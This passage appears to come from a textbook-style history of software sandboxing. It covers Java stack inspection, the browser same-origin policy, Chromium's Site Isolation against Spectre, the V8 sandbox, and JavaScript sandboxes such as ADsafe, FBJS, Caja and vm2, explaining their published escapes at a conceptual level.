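The difference would mean little if explicit elevation had been rare, but over 1,200 library methods eventually used it. Holzinger, Hermann and colleagues found 1,399 direct calls to methods with shortcuts within the Java 8 library. The two figures come from different versions and count different things, so they are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that attackers had plenty of explicit elevations to try. One research firm dominates the sample, which is a more serious reason for caution.

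The same researchers tested whether Java could do without the shortcuts. They found 35 methods that contained one and removed it from 32. To keep existing programs working, they wrapped the library's own calls to these methods in doPrivileged. Two of the remaining three methods had to keep their shortcuts because the permission check used those methods, and without the shortcuts it would have called itself endlessly.

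Java's developers had introduced the shortcuts partly for speed, yet the modified version was at most 1% slower on twelve benchmark programs, because doPrivileged also ends the inspection early. The change blocked four known exploits that had reached the methods through reflection. It did not remove existing deputies that called the methods directly, because the researchers' tool had wrapped those calls in doPrivileged too. A reviewer would still have had to judge each of those calls, but could have found them all by searching for "doPrivileged".

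Removing the shortcuts would also have required some policies to grant broader permissions. One shortcut let a class examine the private members of classes from the same loader. Without it, the class needs a permission that covers the members of every class, because Java's policy language has no narrower permission for this kind of reflection. Holzinger, Hermann and colleagues considered the practical risk small, since the permission doesn't allow code to read or change the private values.

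### Patching one method at a time

In August 2012, attackers widely exploited a confused deputy in Java 7, a library method that passed names to Class.forName, to obtain a restricted class. Oracle responded by adding a check of the entire stack to that method, as the Software Engineering Institute's guideline *SEC52-J. Do not expose methods that use reduced-security checks to untrusted code* explains. In January 2013, attackers exploited the same mistake in a different library class, and Oracle again added a check to one method. Class.forName still worked as before, so any other library method that passed it a name from outside could potentially be exploited the same way.

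The August attack also used an internal class called SunToolkit. *Information regarding recently discovered Java 7 attack* (2012) states that Security Explorations had reported this technique to Oracle in April. On 23 August Oracle told the firm that it had fixed 19 of the 25 issues still outstanding in its main codeline.

The emergency patch of 30 August removed two methods from SunToolkit. *New security issue affecting Java SE 7 Update 7* (Gowdiak, 2012) reports that this stopped all of Security Explorations' full-bypass exploits, even though Oracle had not yet fixed all the bugs behind them. The exploits used different bugs but shared a step that relied on the removed methods. One day after the patch, the firm sent Oracle a new vulnerability that could replace that step, which made some of the unfixed bugs exploitable again. On 18 January 2013, after Oracle had released that month's fix,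 the firm announced in *Java 7 Update 11 confirmed to be vulnerable* that it had found two more flaws and could still bypass the sandbox.

Oracle also closed more of the library to applications. The first release of Java 7 had four restricted packages, Update 11 had eight, and by 2016 Java 8 had 47, not counting subpackages. Holzinger and colleagues do not match each addition to a particular exploit, but they call the increase a dangerous trend because trusted code must never leak a class from any of these packages. SunToolkit was restricted too, yet an applet could obtain it without exploiting any flaw, by looking up the parent class of a publicly accessible object. Listing restricted packages also goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's earlier advice to avoid lists of prohibitions.

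Holzinger and colleagues (2016) calculate that changing or replacing Class.forName and a few similar methods would have stopped 22 of the 61 exploits. Removing these methods at once would have broken existing programs, so they suggested discouraging their use first. Java already had a version of Class.forName that lets the programmer specify the class loader. Holzinger and Bodden later built a prototype that protected private members better (*A Systematic Hardening of Java's Information Hiding*, 2021). It blocked 84% of attacks on those members in a large sample and slowed programs by less than 2% on average. Holzinger and colleagues saw no systematic remedy for the 28 exploits that needed only one vulnerability, because the bugs had little in common.

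Programmers had trouble even finding the next deputy because they had no agreed description of what to look for. *Understanding Caller-Sensitive Method Vulnerabilities* (2015) contrasts these bugs with buffer overflows (writes past the end of a block of memory), which researchers had studied for many years. The paper aims to define unguarded caller-sensitive calls precisely enough for analysis tools to detect them. By 2015, Oracle had increased its scheduled patch releases to four a year.

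More frequent patches did not help when a patch was faulty. Security Explorations reported three of the vulnerabilities behind the four exploits that the shortcut experiment later blocked. The vendor then released a fix that still let attackers use shortcuts, and Security Explorations got three of the four exploits working again with slight changes. Another exploit, written for a 2013 version of Java 7, needed only minor changes to work on Java 8 Update 74 in 2016.

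## The same-origin policy and process isolation in browsers

Java gave administrators a language for writing permissions, but few people used it. JavaScript, which reached browsers at about the same time as applets, runs under the same-origin policy, which nobody has to write out for each site. The policy lets a script read data from its own page's origin (the scheme, host and port of the page's web address) and generally stops it from reading data from any other origin. The encyclopedia article *Same-origin policy* dates the rule to Netscape Navigator 2 in 1995, when it protected only the document object model, the set of objects through which a script reads and changes a page. Browser makers have since extended the rule to other data and, with considerable effort, rebuilt the mechanisms that enforce it.

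### Comparing two addresses

In `https://example.com:8000/news`, the scheme is "https", the host is "example.com" and the port is 8000. The port is a number that identifies one service on that machine. Most addresses omit it, and the browser uses 80 for http and 443 for https. The path, here "/news", isn't part of the origin. The pairs below use examples from the internet standard that defines origins, *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011).

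| First address | Second address | Same origin? |
|---|---|---|
| `http://example.com/` | `http://example.com:80/path/file` | Yes: 80 is the default port, and only the path differs |
| `http://example.com/` | `https://example.com/` | No: the schemes differ |
| `http://example.com/` | `http://www.example.com/` | No: the hosts differ |
| `http://example.com/` | `http://example.com:8080/` | No: the ports differ |

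The scheme matters because an attacker on the network can alter an unencrypted http page in transit. If http and https pages shared an origin, a script in the altered page could read the encrypted one. The full host name matters because different people may control different hosts under one domain. Barth imagines a university where students publish pages under `https://example.edu/~student/` and teachers manage grades at `https://grades.example.edu/`. A student's script can't read the grades, but it can reach everything that belongs to the other students because all their pages share one origin. Barth calls this granularity "a historical artifact".

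An origin identifies a host by its name, not its network address, so the same-origin policy depends on the domain name system. Dean and colleagues had manipulated that system to make an applet connect to a machine behind a firewall.

### Reading, sending and embedding

In the access matrix, origins are both the subjects and the objects. For a script in a page of origin *p* and data of origin *q*, the cell *M*(*p*, *q*) contains "read" if *p* = *q* or if *q* allows it. Nearly every cell contains "send" and "embed".

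Suppose a user is logged in to a bank and opens a hostile page in another tab. A script on the hostile page can't read the account balance, but it can send the bank a request. For most of the web's history, the browser normally attached the bank's cookies to such requests. Cookies are small pieces of data that a site stores in the browser, often to recognise a logged-in user. If the request orders a transfer, the bank sees a valid login and may carry it out. The attack can work even though the attacker never sees the reply. Security engineers call this cross-site request forgery. It is a confused deputy attack, because the browser adds the user's authority to a request the attacker wrote.

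Blocking all requests to other origins would prevent the attack, but as Barth points out, it would also stop users from following links to other origins. Letting a page display content from another origin is a smaller risk. The page's scripts can't read the pixels of an image from another origin, but they can read its height and width. If a site sends a larger image to logged-in users, any page that embeds the image can use its size to detect whether a visitor is logged in to that site.

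Embedded scripts have far more power. When a shop's page loads a script from an analytics firm, the browser runs it with the full authority of the shop's page, regardless of the address it came from. The script can read the delivery address as the customer types it, send it to any server and change the prices on the screen. Under Java's stack inspection, by contrast, a library never gained permissions from its caller.

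A site can also grant this authority by accident. If it inserts a visitor's comment into a page without neutralising any code in it, the browser runs that code as the site's own, a flaw known as cross-site scripting. Serving uploads as images is safer, because an image has none of the authority that an HTML document gets from its origin. But some browsers guessed a file's type from its content, to compensate for servers that mislabelled files. An attacker could then upload a file labelled as an image that the browser would treat as an HTML page.

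### How the exceptions accumulated

Barth describes a security model that "evolved largely organically", and the exceptions show it.

Cookies follow an older and looser rule than the same-origin policy. A server at `shop.example.com` can set a cookie for all of `example.com`, and the browser will send it to every host under that name, on any port. A server can also limit a cookie to one path, but this adds little protection. A script elsewhere in the same origin can open a page at that path in a frame (a page displayed inside another page) and ordinarily read the cookie from there. Barth argues more generally that withholding a privilege from one page while granting it to another in the same origin is ineffective, because browsers don't isolate the two.

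Pages could loosen the same-origin policy by setting the property `document.domain`. If pages at `shop.example.com` and `login.example.com` both set it to `"example.com"`, the browser allowed each to read and change the other. This helped companies that had spread one application over several hosts, but it also exposed a page to any other host under the domain that set the same value.

Cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) lets the server that holds the data decide which other origins may read it. A weather service, for example, can add a header to its replies that names an allowed origin, and the browser then lets scripts from that origin read them. Two pages can also communicate through postMessage. The sender specifies which origin should receive the message, and the browser tells the recipient which origin it came from. The recipient's programmer still has to write code that checks that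 origin before acting on the message.

Chrome has more recently restricted sending requests as well. For years, a public web page could send requests to a printer or router on the user's home network, and some of these devices act on any request from inside the network. According to Chromium's *Quarterly Updates*, Chrome began requiring a permission called Local Network Access in late 2025 before a public site can reach such devices. In 2026 its developers extended this protection to WebSockets and WebTransport, two other ways for a page to exchange data with a server.

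### A privileged browser and confined renderers

Early browsers ran as a single process, so a flaw in the code that decoded images could give an attacker all the user's rights on the computer. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes how Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is built, divides the work. A privileged part, the browser kernel, handles files, the network, cookies and saved passwords. Renderers parse pages, run scripts and draw the result. Each renderer runs in its own process, in a sandbox that blocks most access to the operating system, and must request any other access through the browser kernel.

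The designers moved risky work to the renderers even where this was awkward. For example, to show a site's icon beside its name, the kernel downloads the image and passes it to a renderer to decode. The renderer returns a bitmap, which the kernel copies to the screen. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the image decoder then compromises only the renderer.

The researchers assumed an attacker who knew of an unpatched flaw and could cheaply attract visitors to a malicious site. A domain, a certificate and a server cost about $5, and in an earlier study the researchers had drawn a quarter of a million users for about $50. The design aimed to stop this attacker from installing lasting malware, recording keystrokes in other programs and stealing files. By their count, it would have contained 38 of the 54 code-execution flaws disclosed in rival browsers over the preceding year.

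Chromium's architecture did not protect websites from each other once an attacker controlled a renderer. The renderer alone enforced the same-origin policy, and the browser kernel treated each renderer as acting for the whole web, so a compromised renderer could obtain every site's cookies. Barth and colleagues openly accepted this limitation because it kept the kernel's checks simple and because earlier research browsers that separated sites more strictly had broken existing pages. Chromium used roughly one renderer per tab, but a hostile page could load a victim's site into its own renderer by putting that site in a frame.

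### Spectre

The arrangement depended on renderers having no exploitable flaws. In January 2018, researchers published Spectre, an attack that could leak data even from a renderer without such flaws. It exploits the predictions processors make to save time. When a program reaches a check whose result isn't ready, the processor predicts the result and continues. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work, but traces remain in the cache, a small store of recently used data.

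A hostile script can use this to read memory that the JavaScript engine would never let it read:

1. The script reads valid positions in an array many times, so that the processor learns to expect the engine's length check to succeed.
2. It then asks for a position far beyond the end of the array, where another site's data may lie. While the check is pending, the processor reads the forbidden byte. Say its value is 83.
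3. Still guessing, the processor uses that value to fetch entry 83 of a second array, which belongs to the script.
4. The check fails and the processor discards the results. Entry 83 stays in the cache.
5. The script times how long it takes to read each of the second array's 256 entries. Entry 83 comes back fastest, which reveals the byte.

The engine's length check worked correctly throughout, but its protection depended on the false assumption that a program leaves no trace of instructions it never officially executed. Patching the browser's code therefore could not remove the cause.

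Browser makers first made clocks less precise. This was a weak defense because scripts can build their own clocks in many ways, and can amplify a small time difference until a coarse clock detects it (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019, *Site Isolation*). Browsers also had to disable SharedArrayBuffer, a form of shared memory that scripts can use to build a precise clock, and this disrupted legitimate programs such as AutoCAD. Changing the JavaScript compiler to block dangerous guesses slowed some workloads by up to 15%, and new variants of the attack kept appearing. Chrome's JavaScript team concluded that the compiler approach was impractical. Mozilla reached a similar view about Firefox. Mozilla engineer Anny Gakhokidze called the operating system's separation of processes "the only way" to provide the necessary memory protection (quoted in The Hacker News, 2021).

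### Site Isolation

Google began separating websites into different processes before Spectre, to defend against compromised renderers. Site Isolation locks each renderer process to one site. The browser process (formerly called the kernel) records the lock and refuses requests for any other site's cookies, passwords or stored data. An uncompromised renderer would not make such a request, so the browser process can treat the request as a sign of compromise and shut the renderer down. A Spectre attack can still read the memory of the attacker's own process, but most data worth stealing is now in other processes.

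A site is broader than an origin. It consists of only the scheme and the registered domain, so the origin `https://bar.foo.example.com:8000` belongs to the site `https://example.com`. Reis and colleagues isolated sites rather than origins because of document.domain, an older browser feature that lets pages from different origins within a site change each other's contents. Pages used it in up to 13.4% of page loads. Two pages that might use it this way have to share a process, which limited how finely Chrome could isolate the web by default.

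Separate processes were not enough, because pages are allowed to load scripts and images from other sites. A hostile page could request a victim's private data as if it were a script. This would cause a syntax error, but the data would already be in the attacker's process, where a Spectre attack could read it. Chrome therefore filters replies before they reach the renderer and blocks HTML, XML and JSON (a common data format) from other sites unless the server has allowed sharing. Many servers label JavaScript files as HTML, so the filter also checks the beginning of the file to confirm the label. Trusting the labels alone would have blocked 20% of replies, whereas the filter blocks less than 1%. When it can't confirm the label, it generally lets the reply through, because denying by default would have broken many existing sites.

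The Site Isolation project took five years, and about 350 people changed or added some 450,000 lines of code. Reis and colleagues measured its overhead for users by comparing equal-sized groups of Chrome users on Windows, with and without Site Isolation, over two weeks in October 2018.

| Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Total browser memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
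| Time until a page first shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same after pressing "back" or "forward", 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms |

Across the range of users, memory use rose by 9–13% and the time until a page first showed content rose by at most 2.25%. Overhead grew much less than the number of processes because each process had less to do and Chrome kept a spare one ready. Individual pages could have much higher overhead. One page that needed ten processes used 89% more memory when loaded alone. The researchers built the system they were measuring, but a controlled comparison on ordinary users' machines is still good evidence of its overhead.

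The evidence that it improved security is weaker. Chrome received two reports of same-origin bypasses in the six months after the launch, compared with nine in the six months before. These numbers are small, and bug hunters may have had less reason to look. The stronger argument is that a flaw in a renderer's same-origin checks can't expose data that never enters the renderer.

Site Isolation doesn't separate origins within a site, and it leaves images and media from other sites in the page's process. It also relies on the operating system and processor to keep processes apart, and some attacks related to Spectre can undermine that separation.

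Chrome turned Site Isolation on for all sites on desktop computers in version 67. On Android, where memory is scarcer, version 77 applied it to sites that users log in to, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*. Firefox began rolling out its own version in 2021. In 2025, Chrome's developers were testing isolation by origin on devices with enough memory. In early 2026, they began moving the code that records each process's rights to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. In November 2026, the Debian operating system, which distributes Chromium, listed a new flaw in the current version of the reply filter that let a crafted page bypass Site Isolation. Chromium rated the flaw's severity as low.

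### A sandbox around the JavaScript engine's memory

Site Isolation limits what an attacker gains from a compromised renderer. The V8 sandbox is meant to limit the damage when an attacker has corrupted the memory of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, but doesn't yet control the rest of the renderer.

Its designers assume that such corruption will happen, because V8 contains just-in-time compilers. For example, a script might go through an array, converting each item to a number and writing a result in its place. The compiler might include a check of the array's length before the conversion but omit the check before the write, assuming that the conversion can't change the length. But JavaScript lets an object define its own conversion, so an attacker's object can shrink the array during the conversion and cause the write to land outside it. V8's developers explained in 2024 that rewriting V8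 in Rust would not prevent this, because the compiler's own code may have no memory errors. The error is in the compiler's logic, and the machine code it generates corrupts memory. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) gives the same reason for Google's decision to confine V8's memory instead.

The sandbox reserves one terabyte of address space for the objects that scripts use. It can't contain ordinary pointers, which can refer to any address in the process. An object refers to other data in the sandbox by storing that data's distance from the sandbox's start as a 40-bit number. Since 2⁴⁰ bytes is one terabyte, any value an attacker could write there leads to an address inside the sandbox. To refer to data outside the sandbox, an object stores only a position in a table that the attacker can't modify. The developers measured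 a slowdown of about 1% or less on typical workloads.

According to V8's documentation, the sandbox is designed on the assumption that an attacker can change anything inside it at any time and can read memory outside it, for example through side channels such as Spectre. Only a write that corrupts memory outside the sandbox counts as a violation. This precise definition makes the sandbox easy to test. V8 can give a test program full control of the memory inside, and a special mode then reports whether the program has broken out.

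In 2024 the developers described the version of the V8 sandbox in Chrome 123 as a sort of "beta" and began to pay researchers for finding ways around it. *Q2 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2025) reported that the bypasses were mostly known issues and easily fixed problems in older code, and that a prototype with hardware support was running. By the end of 2025 the team had also built a verifier for V8's bytecode, the intermediate form of a script, to ensure that running it can't corrupt memory outside the sandbox, and planned to ship the verifier where performance allowed. *The V8 Sandbox* (Groß, 2026), a keynote given in January 2026, described the change of aim as a move from "compiler correctness to runtime containment". By mid-2026, Google's bug-hunting AI agent Big Sleep was examining V8 in a fully automated pipeline that confirmed each bug before reporting it.

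### Why the rule has lasted

A browser can work out the same-origin policy for a site it has never seen, because the address contains all the information required. A new website therefore works without the list of each program's needs that Java's administrators had to write, and its owner has to act only to share data with other origins. The owner also usually controls what the server at that address sends, so an origin roughly matches what one party is responsible for.

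Researchers have proposed finer-grained policies. Browsers could treat every address as a separate domain and require consent for each interaction, but Barth considers this too cumbersome for applications made of many files. The research browser Tahoma used a manifest for each web application, similar to a policy file. Reis and colleagues rejected this approach as incompatible with existing sites. They also note that systems with user-defined policies rely on users or third parties to know which features are safe.

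Compatibility also makes the same-origin policy's faults hard to fix. Millions of pages depend on scripts from other origins, and a browser that blocked those scripts would lose its users. The policy's thirty-year survival is therefore weak evidence that the origin was the best unit to choose. It is better evidence that a policy can stay the same while its enforcement mechanism changes, since Chrome moved from checks inside a renderer to separate processes and most sites needed no changes.

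The same-origin policy is simple, but it leaves more work to each site's developers. They have to neutralise code in visitors' comments, check where messages come from and avoid sharing private data with the wrong origins. To stop forged requests, they can put a secret token in each form or mark cookies so that the browser doesn't send them with requests that other sites initiate. They can also use Content Security Policy to restrict which scripts their pages run. But once a page runs an advertiser's script, the same-origin policy gives that script the same access as the page's own code. The developer can instead put the advertisement in a frame from another origin, where it can't read or change the page. The page and the advertisement can then interact only through messages that the developers on both sides have agreed on in advance.

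## Running untrusted scripts in a subset of JavaScript: ADsafe, FBJS and Caja

An advertisement's script in a frame can still open windows and contact servers, and the frame makes it hard for the script and the surrounding page to cooperate. By 2009, Yahoo, Facebook and Google had each built a system (ADsafe, FBJS and Caja, respectively) that put untrusted scripts directly into a page. These scripts could use only part of JavaScript and could reach the browser only through functions that the host supplied. Researchers repeatedly found ways for scripts to escape these restrictions. One team proved two of the four properties that Yahoo claimed for ADsafe and showed that another was false.

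### Strangers' scripts inside the page

*Typed-Based Verification of Web Sandboxes* (Politz, Guha and Krishnamurthi, 2014) describes an advertisement that took over the entire New York Times website and urged visitors to buy fake antivirus software. A newspaper may have good reason to trust its advertising network, but the network accepts scripts from anyone with a credit card.

Douglas Crockford wrote ADsafe at Yahoo for advertisements of this kind. FBJS was Facebook's version of JavaScript for applications that outside programmers wrote and users added to their profile pages. Google's Caja had a wider purpose. Miller, Samuel and colleagues (2008) observed that webmail, blogs and similar services generally removed scripts from other people's content, and they designed Caja so that these services could keep the scripts. Google later used Caja to let people write scripts for their own documents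 and spreadsheets.

All three systems worked in existing browsers and had much the same design:

1. A static filter reads the guest's code before it runs and rejects constructs that are almost certainly unsafe.
2. A rewriting step replaces expressions that are only sometimes dangerous with versions that include a check while the script runs.
3. Wrappers, which are functions in a trusted library, give the guest limited versions of the browser's own objects.

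The wrappers must not leak a single page element, because a script can go from any element to the document that contains it, and from there to the window object, which offers network access, local storage and the user's location. ADsafe therefore gave guests a wrapper called a Bunch, which kept the real elements in a field named `__nodes__`. JavaScript had no private fields, so ADsafe could hide this one only by forbidding guests to use its name.

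Guest code could also reach the window object through the keyword `this`, which refers to that object in an ordinary function call. ADsafe's code checker, JSLint, rejected any guest that used the keyword. FBJS replaced it with a call to a function that returned null if `this` referred to the window. Facebook also added a prefix to each application's variable names, as Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly explain in *Run-Time Enforcement of Secure JavaScript Subsets*. An application that mentioned `document` got `a12345_document`, an object from Facebook's library, instead of the real document.

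### Why filtering the text is not enough

A filter can easily reject `obj.__proto__`. This expression gives access to the object's prototype, another object from which it inherits properties. Many objects share a prototype, so a guest that changes a built-in one can change how the host's own code behaves. But JavaScript also lets a program compute the name of a property while it runs:

```
obj["__pro" + "to__"]
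```

The forbidden name appears nowhere in this text, and no filter can work out every name that an arbitrary program will compute. All three systems therefore required a check at run time. Politz and colleagues compare what became of the expression `obj[name]`:

| System | Rewritten expression |
|---|---|
| ADsafe | `ADSAFE.get(obj, name)` |
| Caja | `$v.r($v.ro('obj'), $v.ro('name'))` |
| FBJS | `a12345_obj[$FBJS.idx(name)]` |

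Facebook and Google inserted these calls automatically. ADsafe's users had to write them by hand, and JSLint rejected code that lacked them.

A check at run time can fail too. Politz and colleagues illustrate this with a wrapper that lets guests divide numbers but should never divide by zero:

```
function safeDiv(x, y) {
    if (y != 0) { return x / y; }
    throw "violation";
}
```

As in the attack on V8's array check, a guest can supply its own conversion to a number, here by passing an object with a `valueOf` method as `y`. The method can return 1 on the first call and 0 on the second. The comparison makes the first call and succeeds, then the division makes the second call and the host divides by zero. To prevent this, the wrapper has to make sure that both values are numbers before it does anything else with them.

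Facebook's check on computed names had the same weakness, as Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly found in *Isolating JavaScript with Filters, Rewriting, and Wrappers*. The function `$FBJS.idx` converted a name to text to compare it with a list of forbidden names, and JavaScript then converted it again to look up the property. An object used as the name could supply "good" for the comparison and the forbidden name "caller" for the lookup.

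Facebook had foreseen this and tried to refuse objects, but its test missed any object without a prototype. In Safari, an application could obtain such an object and escape. Facebook then added a check for Safari. The researchers considered this fix incomplete because other browsers might have similar objects and `$FBJS.idx` itself had not changed. Their own version of the function converts the name once, checks the resulting text and uses that text for the lookup. Wang and Zheng's sandbox for agents' code handles network addresses the same way.

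### From attacks to proofs

To find such flaws systematically, Maffeis and colleagues first had to establish how JavaScript programs behave. They turned the official standard, more than 200 pages of prose and pseudocode, into about 30 pages of formal rules, which they could use to prove by hand what a program can reach.

*Language-based isolation of untrusted JavaScript* reported previously unknown vulnerabilities in ADsafe and FBJS, and proposed subsets of JavaScript that a filter alone could enforce. These subsets had to ban property names computed at run time, which programmers need to read items from an array. The paper therefore added rewriting and wrappers, and proved that the combination isolates guest scripts.

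The host lists the property names that it wants to keep from guests. This list can't include names that JavaScript looks up by itself, such as toString, because the filter can't control those lookups. The theorem states that if a program passes the filter, its rewritten version never reads or writes a property on the list when it runs. It also states that two applications share no global variables except those with certain built-in names.

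The second guarantee covers global variables, but applications on the same page also share JavaScript's built-in objects. In *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (2010), Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly showed that two FBJS applications could exchange messages by attaching a property to the built-in toString function. A hostile application could also replace a method that Facebook's own library relied on. When the library next called that method, the attacker received an object through which it could reach the window. FBJS therefore failed Anderson's requirement that guests be unable to tamper with the checker.

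The same paper describes three holes in ADsafe:

- One library function returned `this`, which a guest could arrange to be the window object.
- Another function created page elements and refused to create scripts, but an object that converted first to "div" and then to "script" passed the check.
- A third returned an object that contained real page elements.

Crockford promptly fixed all three holes. The researchers saw no fundamental flaw in ADsafe's design, but thought the holes showed a need for systematic analysis.

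Caja used references to objects as capabilities, so a host could isolate two guests by giving them separate sets of objects. Maffeis and colleagues proved that this works in a subset of JavaScript modelled on Caja's. The proof did not cover Caja's library or the program that translated guests' ordinary JavaScript into the subset, so it supported Caja's design more than the software Google had deployed.

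In *Automated Analysis of Security-Critical JavaScript APIs* (2011), Ankur Taly, Úlfar Erlingsson and colleagues examined the wrappers' code with a tool they built to trace where references can flow through a library. They wrote that researchers had neglected such libraries partly because JavaScript was "not amenable to static analysis" (quoted in wal.sh's *JavaScript Security*). They found that an ADsafe function for registering add-on libraries did not check the name a guest chose. By choosing `__nodes__`, a guest could make an object that passed for a Bunch. The flaw was real, but the tool could not establish that ADsafe was safe in a browser of the time, because Taly and colleagues had kept the analysis manageable by assuming a stricter form of JavaScript than browsers ran.

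### The proof for ADsafe

ADsafe's library had about 1,800 lines, far fewer than Caja's, but it still contained around 50 calls to functions that checked a condition, 40 tests of a value's type and 60 calls to the browser's functions for changing pages. One missing check could let a script escape the sandbox. In *ADsafety* (2011) and the longer 2014 article, Politz, Eliopoulos and colleagues used a type checker instead of relying on human readers. A type checker is a program that works out what kind of value each expression can have and reports any that don't fit.

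ADsafe came with no precise definition of "safe", so the researchers first had to work one out. They drew up a list of properties from the code and sent it to Crockford, who amended it. The final list had four properties.

| Intended property | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Guests can't load new code while running, or make ADsafe load it for them | Proved |
| Guests can't affect the page outside their own part of it | Beyond the type checker |
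| Guests can't obtain direct references to page elements | Proved |
| Guests on the same page can't communicate with each other | False |

The proof relies on a type called Untrusted, which describes every value a guest may handle. It includes numbers, text, and objects and functions without forbidden fields, but not real page elements or the window object. Every library function that guests can call must accept any Untrusted values, in any number, and return an Untrusted value. The type checker reports an error if such a function could return a page element.

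By the theorem, if every part of the guest starts with the type Untrusted and the library passes the type checker, every part of the guest still has this type after each step of execution. The guest therefore never holds a page element. It can't load new code either, because neither the guest nor the library can use functions such as `eval`, which runs text as a program.

The researchers added 322 annotations to the library to specify types for the checker. Most were routine, since all the functions that guest code can call have the same type, but annotating the internal functions required a deep understanding of the code. They also rewrote some code that the checker could not analyze. Checking the whole library took 20 seconds, and they could easily repeat the check when Crockford changed the code.

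Eleven lines in two functions remained unverified. One of these functions decides whether a property name is forbidden. Much of the library depends on it, so the proof relies on the researchers having read a few lines correctly.

The work exposed several bugs. JSLint missed some forbidden names if the guest put them in quotation marks, which let a guest forge a Bunch and reach the window object. Many library functions assumed their arguments were text, but a guest could pass an object instead, and in Firefox one of these mistakes let a guest run arbitrary code. The checker also reported errors in older versions of ADsafe that contained the flaws found by Maffeis's and Taly's teams. Those teams had used different methods, so this is good evidence that the type Untrusted captures what matters.

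The fourth property failed for the same reason as in FBJS. Politz and colleagues reported a function that gave guests access to an object shared by the whole page, and Crockford fixed it. He then pointed out that guests could still leave messages on a shared built-in function, and withdrew the claim.

### What the theorem assumes about the browser

The theorem is about a model of the browser that the researchers wrote themselves, including 500 lines of types for the browser functions that ADsafe's library uses. The function setTimeout normally runs another function after a delay, but if it receives text, it runs the text as code, so the researchers gave it a type that accepts only functions. If they had overlooked similar behavior elsewhere, the checker would have approved a dangerous call.

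The model also describes the browser after ADsafe's library has started. In older versions of Firefox, some built-in array functions could return the window object, so the library replaced them at startup. The proof assumes this replacement. The researchers pointed out that anyone can confirm it by running the library in a browser.

Several other assumptions limit the result:

- The model follows the third edition of the JavaScript standard, while browsers had moved to the fifth by 2014.
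- It leaves out HTML and style sheets, which can also contain scripts. JSLint checked these separately, and the second property in the table depends partly on that check.
- The researchers tested, but did not prove, that every guest JSLint accepts has the type Untrusted. A host could avoid this assumption by using their type checker instead of JSLint.
- The page must not have added anything to JavaScript's built-in prototypes. Politz and colleagues acknowledge that many pages do so in ways that break ADsafe.

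The last condition causes the most trouble in practice because it applies to the host page's own code. An ADsafe user could install a verified library and still lose the protection by adding an unrelated convenience function to the page.

### Caja's missing specification

Politz and colleagues thought that their method could extend to Caja, but not easily, because Caja covered more of the browser and had many more checks of the kind they had rewritten by hand for ADsafe. Google had asked outside experts to review Caja in 2008. The reviewers found it hard to review, and Politz and colleagues quote their report: "No map states invariants and points to where they are enforced". An invariant is a condition that must always hold, such as "no guest ever has a reference to a page element". The reviewers also asked for documentation of the trusted computing base. Without such a map or documentation,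 a reader could examine a check carefully and still not know whether it was sufficient, or whether the same check was missing elsewhere.

By 2014, Caja's team had disclosed at least a dozen flaws that broke the sandbox, and more followed. In 2016, the wrapper for a function that loads Google's libraries did not check its arguments well enough. According to Reid (2016), in *Caja security advisory 2016-05-31*, guest code could use it to call functions on the host page, though without passing them any arguments.

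A 2019 flaw in Caja arose from a safety measure that renamed disallowed HTML elements, for instance from `<title>` to `<caja-v-title>`, so that they would have no effect. Browsers treat the contents of some elements as plain text, even if they look like HTML. But once Caja renamed such an element, the browser interpreted its contents as HTML, which Caja had never filtered. Reid (2019), in *Caja Security Advisory 2019-06-06*, called this "a complete breach of the Caja DOM sandbox".

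Google archived Caja on 31 January 2021 and stopped fixing its security flaws. According to the notice, Caja had not kept up with research on web security, and Google's engineers and outsiders had reported several vulnerabilities. Google recommended its Closure toolkit to people who used Caja to sanitize HTML and style sheets, but named no replacement for running other people's scripts. Facebook has also retired FBJS.

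In 2021, Jupyter Notebook, a program for writing and running code in documents, still used an outdated version of Caja to sanitize its input. Launchpad's *CVE 2021-32798* records that a malicious notebook could use a publicly known Caja bypass to run code on the victim's computer as soon as the victim opened the notebook.

### Hardened JavaScript

Caja's designers also worked to change JavaScript itself. *Google Caja*, a retrospective by a project member, credits Mark Miller's advocacy for the existence of Object.freeze, a standard function that makes an object's properties unchangeable. The work continues as Secure ECMAScript (SES) and Hardened JavaScript, with funding from Agoric, a company that uses it for blockchain programs. Before any guest starts, a function called lockdown freezes all of JavaScript's built-in objects, so guests can't leave messages on toString or replace methods that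 the host relies on. SES also substitutes safe versions of dangerous built-in functions, so guests may use names that ADsafe had to forbid, and their code doesn't need a separate filter. Politz and colleagues note that somebody would still have to verify the code that prepares this environment. The host must also decide which other objects to give each guest, and a careless choice can still let a guest do harm with objects it is allowed to use.

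### New sandboxes with old holes

Programmers have continued to build sandboxes inside ordinary JavaScript. Michiel Borkent's SCI runs Clojure programs and limits them to an allowlist of functions. But Borkent warns in *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe* that guest programs can escape when SCI runs on JavaScript. The allowed function aget reads items from an array, but it can also read any other property by name. A guest can use it to read the "constructor" property of a piece of text, and then the "constructor" property of the result. This yields a function that turns text into executable code. ADsafe banned the name "constructor" for the same reason.

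The library vm2 has the longest record of escapes. It runs untrusted scripts inside programs on Node.js, which executes JavaScript outside the browser. The CyberSec Guru's *Security Alert* lists one escape with a vulnerability number from 2022 and six with numbers from 2023. After the last of these, in July 2023, the maintainer Patrik Simek announced the end of the project. Developers revived it in late 2025, and another escape followed in January 2026. It worked by manipulating promises, the objects JavaScript uses to represent results that aren't ready yet.

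In May 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) described a flaw in the vm2 sandbox, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that let a guest run commands on the host without any help from the host's code. The developers said it affected only Node.js 25, according to heise's *Node.js 25*. The security company Socket found that Node.js 24 and versions of vm2 going back to 0.2.2 were also vulnerable, according to a summary on daily.dev. The attack uses a recent addition to the JavaScript engine for handling errors. A new language feature therefore seems to have opened a hole in a sandbox whose code had not changed, and the sandbox's developers have to look for such holes whenever JavaScript gains features.

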